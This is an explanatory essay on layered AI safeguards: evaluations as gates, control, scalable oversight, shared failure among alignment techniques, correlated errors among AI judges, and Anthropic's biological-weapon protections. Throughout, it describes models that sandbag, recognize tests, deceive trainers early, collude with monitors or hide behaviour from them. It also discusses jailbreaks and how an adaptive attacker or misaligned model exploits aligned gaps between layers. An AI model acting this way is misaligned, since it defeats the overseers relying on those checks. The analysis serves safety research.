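# Defense in depth for AI safety: what evaluations do alongside control, oversight, interpretability and governance

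## What defense in depth means and what each layer does

Defense in depth means using several safeguards against the same harm, so that the failure of one is not enough to cause that harm. In AI safety, most of the harms are large, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting against its developer's intentions in a way that people cannot undo. No existing safeguard reliably prevents either on its own. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users find wordings that get past the training, and attackers also get past some of the filters that developers add. Developers therefore combine imperfect safeguards, called layers, hoping that each will stop what the previous one missed.

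Evaluations are tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Companies and governments base their decisions about releasing a model partly on the results. Evaluations are an unusual layer of defense because, unlike filters, they don't stop harm directly.

### Where the idea comes from

Defense in depth began as a military strategy, according to its topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A commander who expects the front line to break prepares more positions behind it, so an attacker who gets through has to fight again. Nuclear engineers applied the principle to reactors. In a typical nuclear power plant, the radioactive material is held in ceramic fuel pellets, which are sealed in metal tubes inside a steel vessel, which is itself inside a containment building. Plants also have emergency cooling systems and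 evacuation plans in case those barriers fail.

Most people now associate defense in depth with the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in industries such as aviation and medicine. In his model, each safeguard is a slice with holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from slips by the people doing the work. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, include poor design and staff shortages, and can exist in an organization for years before they contribute to an accident.

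Stacking layers of defense can let through far fewer attacks than a single layer would, depending on how much the layers' failures overlap. If three layers each let through one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. But if the same attacks beat all three layers, one in ten still gets through, as it would with a single layer.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, worked out a version of this for the largest harms there are. Their three layers follow the course of a disaster. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe happens at all, response lowers the chance that it grows to a global scale, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone or rules out recovery. They write the probability that a given risk ends in extinction as

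p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures, the formula does not assume independence. A risk that is hard to prevent for the same reason that it is hard to respond to simply has a high g. The price is that someone has to estimate g and e for a world in which the earlier layers have already failed, and there is usually little data about such a world.

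Because p is the product of c, g and e, cutting any one of them by some proportion cuts p by the same proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 0.2, g is 0.5 and e is 0.2, which makes p equal to 0.02. Cutting c by 0.1 halves p to 0.01, while cutting g by 0.1 lowers p only to 0.016. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which of the three factors one can halve most often. For a large asteroid strike, g is close to 1 and nearly impossible to reduce, so money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food. Where every layer has a decent chance of working, a large enough budget ends up spread over all three, because the cheap improvements to any one layer run out. A small budget may run out before they do, so concentrating it on one layer can be right.

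They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between layers. They do discuss events that weaken several defenses at once, using the deadliest accident in aviation history as an example. A terrorist attack on one airport had diverted traffic to another, where congestion prevented the usual precaution of separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. Two planes then collided on the runway.

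### The layers in AI safety

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carry the Swiss cheese picture over to AI. Their report is a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts wrote or guided. It compares AI safeguards to the measures against infectious disease: vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time, and together they cut infections substantially. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) condenses the scheme into four layers, which follow the life of a model:

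- Training interventions change the model itself, for instance by filtering dangerous biology out of its training data or teaching it to refuse certain requests.
- Deployment interventions surround the model while people use it. Filters on inputs and outputs belong here, as do limits on what the model can reach.
- Post-deployment monitoring traces what happens afterwards, with tools such as watermarks in generated images.
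- Societal resilience lies outside the AI industry altogether. A company that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders, whatever advice the customer got from a chatbot.

An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) used the same picture only for technical safeguards, and the 2026 edition added resilience. This addition matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the refusal training from these models and run them where no developer is watching, and nobody can recall them, so much of the remaining protection has to come from resilience.

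The individual layers have large gaps. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also cite developers' figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, which show that the success rate of one common kind of attack fell but stayed relatively high. They say that evidence on how well risk management works in practice is limited, and that most resilience measures lack testing. The case for combining layers therefore rests more on the logic of layering than on measured results. Bengio and colleagues add that layering applies mainly to accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may help less with diffuse effects on society.

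Researchers more often divide the field by kind of work than by stage. Evaluations are like a driving test, which checks whether a learner can handle traffic before getting a license but doesn't make the learner any safer. For example, a developer might give a new model a series of hacking exercises to catch a dangerous skill or bad habit that nobody had noticed.

AI control starts from the more pessimistic assumption that a model may be misaligned, meaning that it acts against what its developer intended. Control aims to prevent such a model from causing serious harm by isolating the machines it runs on, restricting its access and monitoring its actions. Banks use similar safeguards when they keep logs and don't let any one employee move large sums alone. These safeguards work even if the bank doesn't know which employee is dishonest.

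Scalable oversight deals with work that the supervisor cannot judge without help. It uses AI systems to help people find flaws in another system's output, much as a homeowner who cannot tell good wiring from bad can still follow a second electrician who points out a fault in the first one's work. These methods are meant to catch answers that look right but are wrong. Such answers do more damage when developers train a model on people's approval, because the model then learns to produce more of them.

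Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, could reveal problems that don't show in the model's behavior. For instance, a model might behave well during a test only because it recognizes the test.

Governance covers the company rules, audits and laws that decide who must act on safety evidence. A thermometer in a restaurant's refrigerator doesn't protect customers if the cook can ignore it, but a health inspector can close the kitchen. Governance guards against similar human failures, such as a developer releasing a model despite a warning or a competitor never checking its own model for dangers.

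### Google DeepMind's two lines of defense

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to combine these layers. The plan concerns artificial general intelligence, such as a system that matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It addresses two sources of severe harm, misuse by people and misalignment of the model. Shah, Irpan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, describe the plan as a research agenda with many open problems.

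The plan has two lines of defense against misalignment. In the first, developers try to align the model. They start by getting a good signal about which outputs are acceptable. Once a model is more capable than its supervisors, this requires scalable oversight, which the plan calls amplified oversight. In one version, two copies of the model point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Developers then train the model on that signal and search for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly, so they can train on those too.

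The second line of defense is built on the assumption that the first has failed. It borrows from computer security and treats the model as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions, logging and sandboxes (closed environments from which the model cannot affect anything outside). A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to more capable monitors that use more compute and may themselves use amplified oversight. Interpretability is not part of either line, but researchers hope it will strengthen both, for instance by checking whether a model's explanation matches the computation behind its answer. Shah and colleagues said in 2025 that the research was not yet mature enough for such uses.

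Two lines of defense protect better than one if they fail for different reasons. Here, the first fails if training goes badly, and the second fails if monitoring is weak or containment leaks. The plan itself describes ways this separation could break down. The monitors are AI models too, and if they are misaligned, they might not report what they detect. Training poses a subtler problem, because a developer who sees the monitor keep catching bad behavior will want to train the model until the monitor stops flagging it. The model may then learn to hide the behavior instead of giving it up, so a step that seemed to improve the first line would have left the monitor unable to detect the problem. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training.

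The plan does not cover governance, so it describes itself as "only half of the picture." Governance matters because, if one company protects its models and another does not, an attacker can use the second company's model.

### What an evaluation contributes

A model that does very well on a test of troubleshooting in a virology laboratory is just as dangerous after the test as before. Any gain in safety comes from how people use the score, and they can use it in three main ways.

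One use of evaluations is as a gate, where the result determines whether work may proceed or which safeguards are required. In Google DeepMind's procedure for misuse, analysts first describe plausible paths from a model to a severe harm. They set a capability threshold at which such a path would open, and translate it into a score on a set of tasks. A model that stays below the score needs no special protection against that path. If a model reaches the score, the company adds security and access measures, which it tries to prepare in advance by forecasting when models will reach the threshold.

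Many companies have written rules of this kind, called if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They describe a version of Meta's framework that permits release with suitable measures at moderate risk, forbids release at high risk and stops development at critical risk. The protection these frameworks provide depends heavily on how developers treat unclear results. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Under that approach, a developer must show that a model is safe before using weaker safeguards. If the developers had waited for a clear positive result, they would have released the same models with less protection.

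A second use of evaluations is to test another layer, with a red team, a group that plays the attacker, trying to get past the filter or the monitor. Real attackers may put in far more effort than any red team can, so Shah and colleagues propose to compensate by telling the team exactly how the defenses work or by loosening them. They also want the team to be separate from the people who built the defenses, because builders testing their own work may have the same blind spots they had when building it. For misalignment, the equivalent is a control evaluation. The red team prompts or retrains the model to try to cause a harmless stand-in for real damage, and the evaluators see how far it gets. Because the red team supplies the bad intent and the test measures only the safeguards, nobody has to know whether the original model is misaligned.

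Third, tests provide evidence for an overall judgment of risk. Engineers in other industries write up such judgments as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Shah and colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer could make about misalignment, some of which rely on tests more than others.

| Argument | Why severe harm would not happen | Main evidence | Standing in 2025 |
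|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause it even if it tried | Capability evaluations | Suitable for models of the time, perhaps not for long |
| Supervision | People would notice and step in | Control evaluations | Needs monitors that do not collude with the model |
| Incentives | Training gave the model the intended goal | Analysis of the training process | Hard to show that training covered enough situations |
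| Understanding | Analysis of the model certifies its outputs as safe | Interpretability | Far off |

Evaluations depend more on the other layers of defense as models become more capable. While models are weak, capability tests can nearly establish safety by showing that a model is unable to cause serious harm. As models improve, that argument stops working, and the case for safety relies more on supervision. Evaluations then test the safeguards themselves, which is only possible if those safeguards exist.

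### What a test can and cannot establish

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is an early and fairly severe account of the limits of evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their argument starts from an asymmetry in test results. Completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, but a failure may be due to either the model or the way it was tested.

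An evaluation can understate what a model can do if the model has poor scaffolding, meaning the surrounding software that gives it tools and a way of working. On a computer security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt. When allowed several attempts, it exploited all of them, twenty times the original share.

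Even a positive result shows only that a capability exists under the conditions of the test, and a separate argument is needed to show that it could lead to harm. A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but real attacks differ from test questions. Barnett and Thiergart stress that models may do better in the world than on the test, where they can use approaches that the testers never considered, while Bengio and colleagues find that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

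For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart allow that tests could in principle be enough. Testers only have to be better than any likely attacker at finding what a model could do, and it helps that they can use versions without safety training and retrain the model for the dangerous task. But if someone steals the model's parameters, or the developer publishes them, attackers can do roughly the same. A reassuring misuse evaluation therefore depends on another layer, computer security, and Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that leading developers' security was far from good enough against determined states.

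Forecasting is harder. A gate works best with some warning, and developers hope to get it from precursor capabilities, lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap between the two may be so short that both appear between scheduled tests, or that both may appear at once because they have a common cause. More frequent testing helps only in the first case. Google DeepMind's plan, by contrast, relies on approximate continuity, the assumption that general capabilities do not jump far when computing power and research effort grow gradually. Both views can be right, since a particular skill could appear suddenly while general ability rises smoothly. In that case, smooth general progress would give little assurance of a warning before the specific skill a gate tests for.

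The timing of tests matters more for misalignment than for misuse. A company that discovers a dangerous skill after training can still keep the model from the public. If the danger is the model's own conduct, training it and using it inside the company may already be risky, so a test just before release may come after the risk has begun.

A misaligned model may also work against its testers. It might sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Retraining the model on the task can sometimes reveal the hidden ability, but this requires examples of correct answers, and nobody has examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Testers can also set honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm unobserved. A model that tries to do harm has shown that it is misaligned, but if it does nothing harmful, testers can't tell whether it is aligned or recognized the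 trap.

Barnett and Thiergart write that a failed attempt to draw out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. This seems right for a single attempt with ordinary effort, but too strong for a long series of attempts by skilled people with every advantage, at least for the kind of misuse that they think testers could rule out. Google DeepMind's inability argument relies on evidence from such attempts. There is no comparable reason to trust a long run of negative results when the model may be working against the test. Later evidence mostly supports Barnett and Thiergart on this point, as Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

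Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers should keep testing but should not make tests their main safeguard. A positive result marks "the latest point at which action must be taken", and a careful developer would act sooner. They recommend thresholds well below the level of real danger, outside auditors with the same access as the company's own staff, layered computer security and continuous monitoring for signs of misalignment. They admit that these measures together are still not adequate. Their argument concerns methods of judging a model by its observed behavior, so it would not cover evidence from inside the model, if interpretability could supply such evidence reliably.

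## When layers fail together: a study of seven alignment techniques

Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to use other safeguards alongside their tests. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail under the same conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared weaknesses among seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. They knew of no earlier work devoted to this question. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

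Their analysis is theoretical, with no experiments, and they call it exploratory and uncertain. It covers only techniques that shape the model itself through training or design. It excludes evaluations, monitoring and governance, although the two authors consider these promising additions to a stack because they work so differently from the techniques studied.

### Seven techniques and seven conditions

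Two of the techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the people with an AI model that judges answers against written principles.

Three more techniques are for models more capable than their supervisors. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor labels examples and developers train a stronger model on them, hoping it will do better than the supervisor instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated distillation and amplification, or iterated amplification for short, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces and gives them to weaker AI systems. Developers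 then train a new model to match what the person and the weaker systems achieved together, and repeat the process with the new model as a helper.

In representation engineering, researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The seventh technique, Scientist AI, is a system proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others. It would explain observations and answer questions, with explicit uncertainty, but wouldn't pursue goals in the world.

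Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes concern only one family of techniques. If people found lies as easy to defend as truths, for instance, debate would fail but representation engineering would not. The study concentrates on seven general conditions that could defeat many techniques at once:

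- Safety costs more, in money or lost performance, than developers are willing or able to pay. RLHF does well here because it makes models more useful, so companies want it anyway. Iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task, and a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. People cannot give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own skills, which is a problem for RLHF. Debate also has a human judge, and gorillas could not judge a debate between humans.
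- Strong deception emerges early in training, with the model pretending to share its developers' goals. Such a model could fake its way through RLHF. It might also fool representation engineering, which developers apply after the model has acquired its abilities.
- AI systems collude. The two debaters could cooperate against the judge, and the AI that gives feedback in RLAIF could cooperate with the one in training. RLHF has no second AI to collude with.
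- Training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. Researchers have produced it by training models to write insecure code. Those models had already gone through RLHF, which evidently did not prevent it.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, so feedback from people or from other models is less reliable.
- Good behavior in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways. A model might learn to be honest only in situations that resemble its training.

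For each of the 49 pairings, they asked what the technique relies on and whether the condition would remove it. In their verdicts below, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
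| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no* | no* | no | no | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear* | no | unclear | no | no | no |

At the three asterisks, the paper's prose gives a worse verdict than its table, counting the condition as a failure mode.

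Dangerous generalization is the most common problem, threatening every technique except Scientist AI. Extreme or sudden capability gains, emergent misalignment and the difficulty of judging answers each threaten four techniques. Early deception also threatens four, or five if the paper's text is right about iterated amplification.

The overlap is greatest among the cheap techniques. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. A developer who combined RLAIF with weak-to-strong generalization would therefore have two layers that could fail under exactly the same listed conditions. The authors conclude that relying on these three techniques carries high risk. They suggest that publicly funded projects pursue Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since private companies are unlikely to accept the cost. They also recommend research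 on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalization is the only listed condition that clearly threatens both.

The finding about the three techniques that need few resources seems the most solid, because all three add a round of feedback to a model that already has most of its abilities. The case for iterated amplification is weaker because, going by the paper's text, it has four failure modes, while representation engineering has two and needs far fewer resources.

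The categories can also make techniques look more alike than they are. The second condition covers both extreme capability and sudden jumps in capability. RLHF is vulnerable to extreme capability because people cannot judge superhuman work, whereas weak-to-strong generalization is vulnerable to sudden jumps because each generation of models has to supervise the next. If capability rose slowly to superhuman levels, RLHF might therefore fail while weak-to-strong generalization kept working, although both have the same rating in the table.

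A table of separate failure conditions can also make techniques look more independent than they are, because it doesn't show how often the conditions occur together. Take debate and representation engineering. Of these two techniques, a capability jump threatens only debate, and early deception threatens only representation engineering. But a sudden jump in capability could be what makes a model able to deceive its developers, in which case both techniques would fail at once.

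Developers also can't simply combine all seven techniques. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas today's models learn most of their abilities first. Scientist AI would require designing models differently. Dung and Mai point out that developers could keep such techniques in reserve and, for instance, change their training method if models started to resist being shut down.

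The same reasoning can extend to the layers the study left out. A model that deceives its trainers would probably deceive its testers too, so early deception threatens behavioral tests much as it threatens RLHF. Barnett and Thiergart warned that scheduled tests could also miss a sudden jump in ability. Containment is more likely to fail independently of the other layers, since a machine without an internet connection stays offline whether or not its model is honest. But an extremely capable model might still find a way out that nobody had thought to close.

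### The arithmetic of shared failure

Dung and Mai use an extreme example to show how much independence matters. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ when the failures are independent, but 0.1 when they are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, a single technique with a failure probability of 0.01 would be a tenth as likely to fail as the whole stack.

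Most real stacks probably lie between these extremes. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes several layers fail at once. The EA Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply. In AI safety, two filters could miss the same unfamiliar wording because they were trained on the same examples.

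To see how much a common cause matters, take three layers that each fail 10% of the time, and suppose that a shared cause defeats all three in 2% of cases. These numbers, like those in the calculations that follow, are invented for illustration. In the other 98% of cases the layers fail independently, each with probability q. For each layer's failures to add up to 10%, q has to satisfy

0.02 + 0.98 × q = 0.10

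which makes q about 0.082. The probability that all three layers fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × q³ ≈ 0.0205

or 2.05%. Under full independence it would be 0.1%, so the shared cause makes joint failure about twenty times as likely. Someone who tested the layers one at a time would see nothing wrong, because each would still fail 10% of the time.

Adding a fourth layer of the same kind would lower the chance of joint failure only from 2.05% to about 2.00%, and no number of further layers could bring it below 2%. With three layers, halving the chance of the shared cause to 1% would cut joint failure to about 1.07%, even if each layer still failed 10% of the time overall. So the owner of the security system should buy a second power supply before more cameras.

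### Why a gate differs from a parallel layer

These calculations assume parallel layers, where an attack has to get past every one. An evaluation used as a gate is different because its result determines which other layers are present. Similarly, when a medical test determines who receives treatment, a false negative leaves a sick patient untreated, however good the treatment is.

Consider a model that really does have a dangerous capability. Let m be the probability that the test misses it. After a negative result the developer uses weak safeguards, under which the probability of harm is w. After a positive result it uses strong safeguards, under which the probability is s. The overall probability of harm is

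m × w + (1 − m) × s

If m is 0.2, w is 0.5 and s is 0.01, this comes to 0.1 + 0.008, or 10.8%. If the developer kept the strong safeguards on regardless of the test result, the probability would be 1%. Most of the risk comes from dangerous models that the test misses, so even perfect strong safeguards would leave a 10% chance of harm. To keep the risk within twice the level with strong safeguards always on, the test could miss no more than about 2% of dangerous models.

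The same test can serve as a parallel layer if the developer gives every model the strong safeguards and also cancels the release of any model that tests positive. Harm after release then requires both a missed capability and a failure of the strong safeguards, which has a probability of m × s, or 0.2%. This assumes the safeguards work equally well on models the test missed. They may not, since a model that can hide a skill from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from a monitor.

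Developers still have a reason to use gates, because strong safeguards cost money and can block legitimate work, and many models don't need them. But the arithmetic supports treating unclear results as positive, as several developers did in 2025. This lowers m, though it also means that some harmless models get strong safeguards.

### Evidence that AI models share errors

The 2% common cause above was an assumption, but researchers have measured how much errors overlap when AI models check the work of other AI models. Several of the layers described so far depend on such checks, including the monitors in Google DeepMind's plan.

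Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Simple agreement would be misleading. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. The measure therefore compares the agreement that researchers observe, c_obs, with the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

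κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean more similar mistakes. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

They applied it to 130 models, which they sorted into five groups by accuracy. Within each group, they compared every model with those from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for oversight, since people are likely to rely more on AI checkers as models improve and their mistakes become harder to find.

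In another experiment, nine models judged answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%. In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model gained more when its supervisor made different mistakes from its own.

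Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations and that they had to measure similarity on multiple-choice questions. Tieman and Markou (2026) object in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that the measure also counts agreement on right answers, even though a backup matters only when something goes wrong.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched one third of the time. Here too, more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

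Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three models come from different companies, and each was right 91 to 93% of the time. Yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The cause is still unknown, but question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the result. Across the six frontier models in the study, the correlation hardly changed after an adjustment for how difficult each question was for weaker models.

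To show what such correlations cost, Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the estimate is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The main panel of ten smaller judges had a correlation of about 0.21, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation stayed the same, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most one divided by the correlation, or about five independent judges. These estimates describe how much information the panel's average error rate contains, so they do not directly predict how often a majority vote will be right.

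*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss: its panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found the problem in forecasting, where the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

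In the comparison by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different providers had about as much error in common as three Google models did. Errors were much less correlated (0.07) between a frontier model and a smaller open-weight one. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But judges that make different mistakes are of limited use if they make too many. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok, at 93.3%.

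Tieman and Markou propose a way to look for useful differences between models before combining them. They used a compression program to find shared patterns in the ordinary answers of 38 models, then compared the results with the models' errors on other questions. Pairs with fewer shared patterns tended to share fewer errors on all ten sets of benchmarks, although the relationship was modest.

Safeguards that work by different mechanisms may do better together than similar ones. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions missed 5.2% when used together. Testers who measured the judges separately and multiplied their miss rates, as if the failures were independent, would have expected 1.1%, almost five times too low. A judge and a set of fixed rules, by contrast, failed almost independently. Safeguard evaluations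 therefore have to test the whole stack and record which cases get past every layer.

These measurements make it a poor default to assume that layers fail independently, particularly when they are built from similar models. But most of the measurements come from quizzes, forecasts and choices between two answers, so they don't establish that monitors would miss the same act of sabotage by a capable model.

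### When an adversary looks for the gaps

None of these measurements involved an attacker who studied the safeguards and adapted to them. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes line up by chance, but an intelligent adversary can search for holes that line up. OscarD argues that a capable enough attacker might get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, ordinary antivirus programs and firewalls would not stop a state's hackers from using a software flaw that nobody else knows about. One highly secure barrier would be better in such cases. If nobody can build a strong enough barrier, the same argument supports not building the dangerous system.

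A simple calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose that three independent layers each stop nine in ten attempts. An attacker who has to beat all three at once, and learns nothing from failing, needs 1,000 attempts on average. But an attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt, and can combine tricks that beat different layers, needs an average of only ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total. A single barrier that stops 99 in 100 attempts would take an average of 100 attempts to beat, so it is weaker than the three layers against the first attacker but stronger against the second.

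Defenders of layering reply that a layer can be useful without stopping the attacker. OscarD also makes this point. An outpost that cannot stop an invading army can still delay it and warn the main force. To include warnings in the calculation, suppose that each failed attempt has a 50% chance of alerting someone who then shuts the attacker out permanently. If the attacker beats a layer with probability p on each attempt, the chance of beating it before an alarm is

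p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.5)

For p = 0.1 this is about 18%, so the attacker gets through all three layers about 0.6% of the time. The attacker gets through the single strong barrier, with p = 0.01, about 2% of the time. With a working alarm, the three weak layers are therefore better than the strong one.

Suppose the attacker is capable enough to succeed in nine of ten attempts on each weak layer. The chance of getting through all three before an alarm rises to 85%, because there are few failures to notice. A single barrier that still stopped nine in ten of this attacker's attempts would reduce that chance to 18%. The reply to the objection therefore holds at intermediate levels of capability, where attackers fail often enough to be detected. If progress is gradual, developers may have some time in that range to learn from the attempts they catch, but weak layers would add little against a vastly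 superhuman model.

Even in the middle range, alarms help only if someone acts on them and the attacker cannot start again. If a company closes a person's account, that person may be able to open another. A misaligned model may have fewer chances, since its developer could withdraw or retrain every copy after one clear attempt. But the model might wait until it was confident of success.

Preferring one strong barrier assumes that someone can build it and know that it is strong. OscarD would rather show that a superintelligent system is safe with one strong, easily checked argument than with many weaker ones, but concedes that such strong arguments are rare and may contain unforeseen flaws. Suppose a barrier is expected to fail only once in 1,000 cases, but there is a 5% chance that the argument for it is wrong and the barrier is useless. The overall probability of failure is then about 5.1%,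 nearly all of it due to the possible error in the argument. An independent second layer that failed one time in ten would reduce this to about 0.5%.

Another commenter on the post objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent first one might fail. They don't treat layering as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD replied that limited budgets still force a choice. Extra layers also make a system harder to understand, and their interactions can give attackers new openings.

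Not building the system would avoid the need for any barrier, but a rule against building it could also fail. Dung and Mai consider a rule that nobody may build AI more capable than the systems of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but so many people would benefit from more capable ones that the rule would be unlikely to hold. This is an extreme case, and holding back one dangerous model would mean giving up much less. Dung and Mai say that developers should proceed more cautiously if their safeguards tend to fail together. Commercial pressure discourages that caution, and it can weaken several safeguards at once because most of them, like caution, take time or money.

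## Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Earlier tests had indicated that previous models could not help a novice build a biological weapon, but the results for Opus 4 were inconclusive. Anthropic therefore applied the protections it would use if the model did have this ability.

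### Why Claude Opus 4 got stricter protections

Anthropic's rules at the time set a threshold called CBRN-3, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with only basic scientific or technical training obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. Models at the threshold required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's previous top model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it had improved on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company therefore decided to apply the safeguards to its next top model in advance, partly to find their faults before it needed them.

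Anthropic's *System card* for the new models reports the results of a wide range of biological tests. Some were question sets on virology and laboratory work. In others, experts probed the model for dangerous help, or people tried to plan how to acquire a weapon with and without the model. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved differently in kind from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model that came out at the same time, improved less, and Anthropic released it under the older ASL-2 protections.

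Ruling a danger out and proving it present require different evidence. To rule it out, testers choose tasks that any dangerous model could do, and show that this model fails them even after a serious effort to draw out its full abilities. Passing those tasks doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. To prove that, testers would have to show that people with basic training get much closer to a weapon with the model than without it. Opus 4 did too well on the tasks for Anthropic to rule the danger out, and nobody had tested whether it gave people that much help.

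A model's status can stay uncertain for a long time, because question sets are quick to run and trials with people are slow. Anthropic wrote that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. It was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 when it released the model, and it reserved the right to return to the older protections.

### What each layer does

Anthropic designed the safeguards with novice attackers in mind. The experts it consulted expected a novice to need weeks or months of work and dozens of questions to make a weapon, with many chances to fail. The safeguards therefore aim to block sustained help, and Anthropic accepts that the model may reveal a single widely available fact. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past the safeguards on most questions in a field, because a jailbreak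 that works on only one question would not give a novice enough help to complete a project.

Refusal training is the oldest layer and covers the widest range of harms, but anyone can look up universal jailbreaks that defeat it in most AI models.

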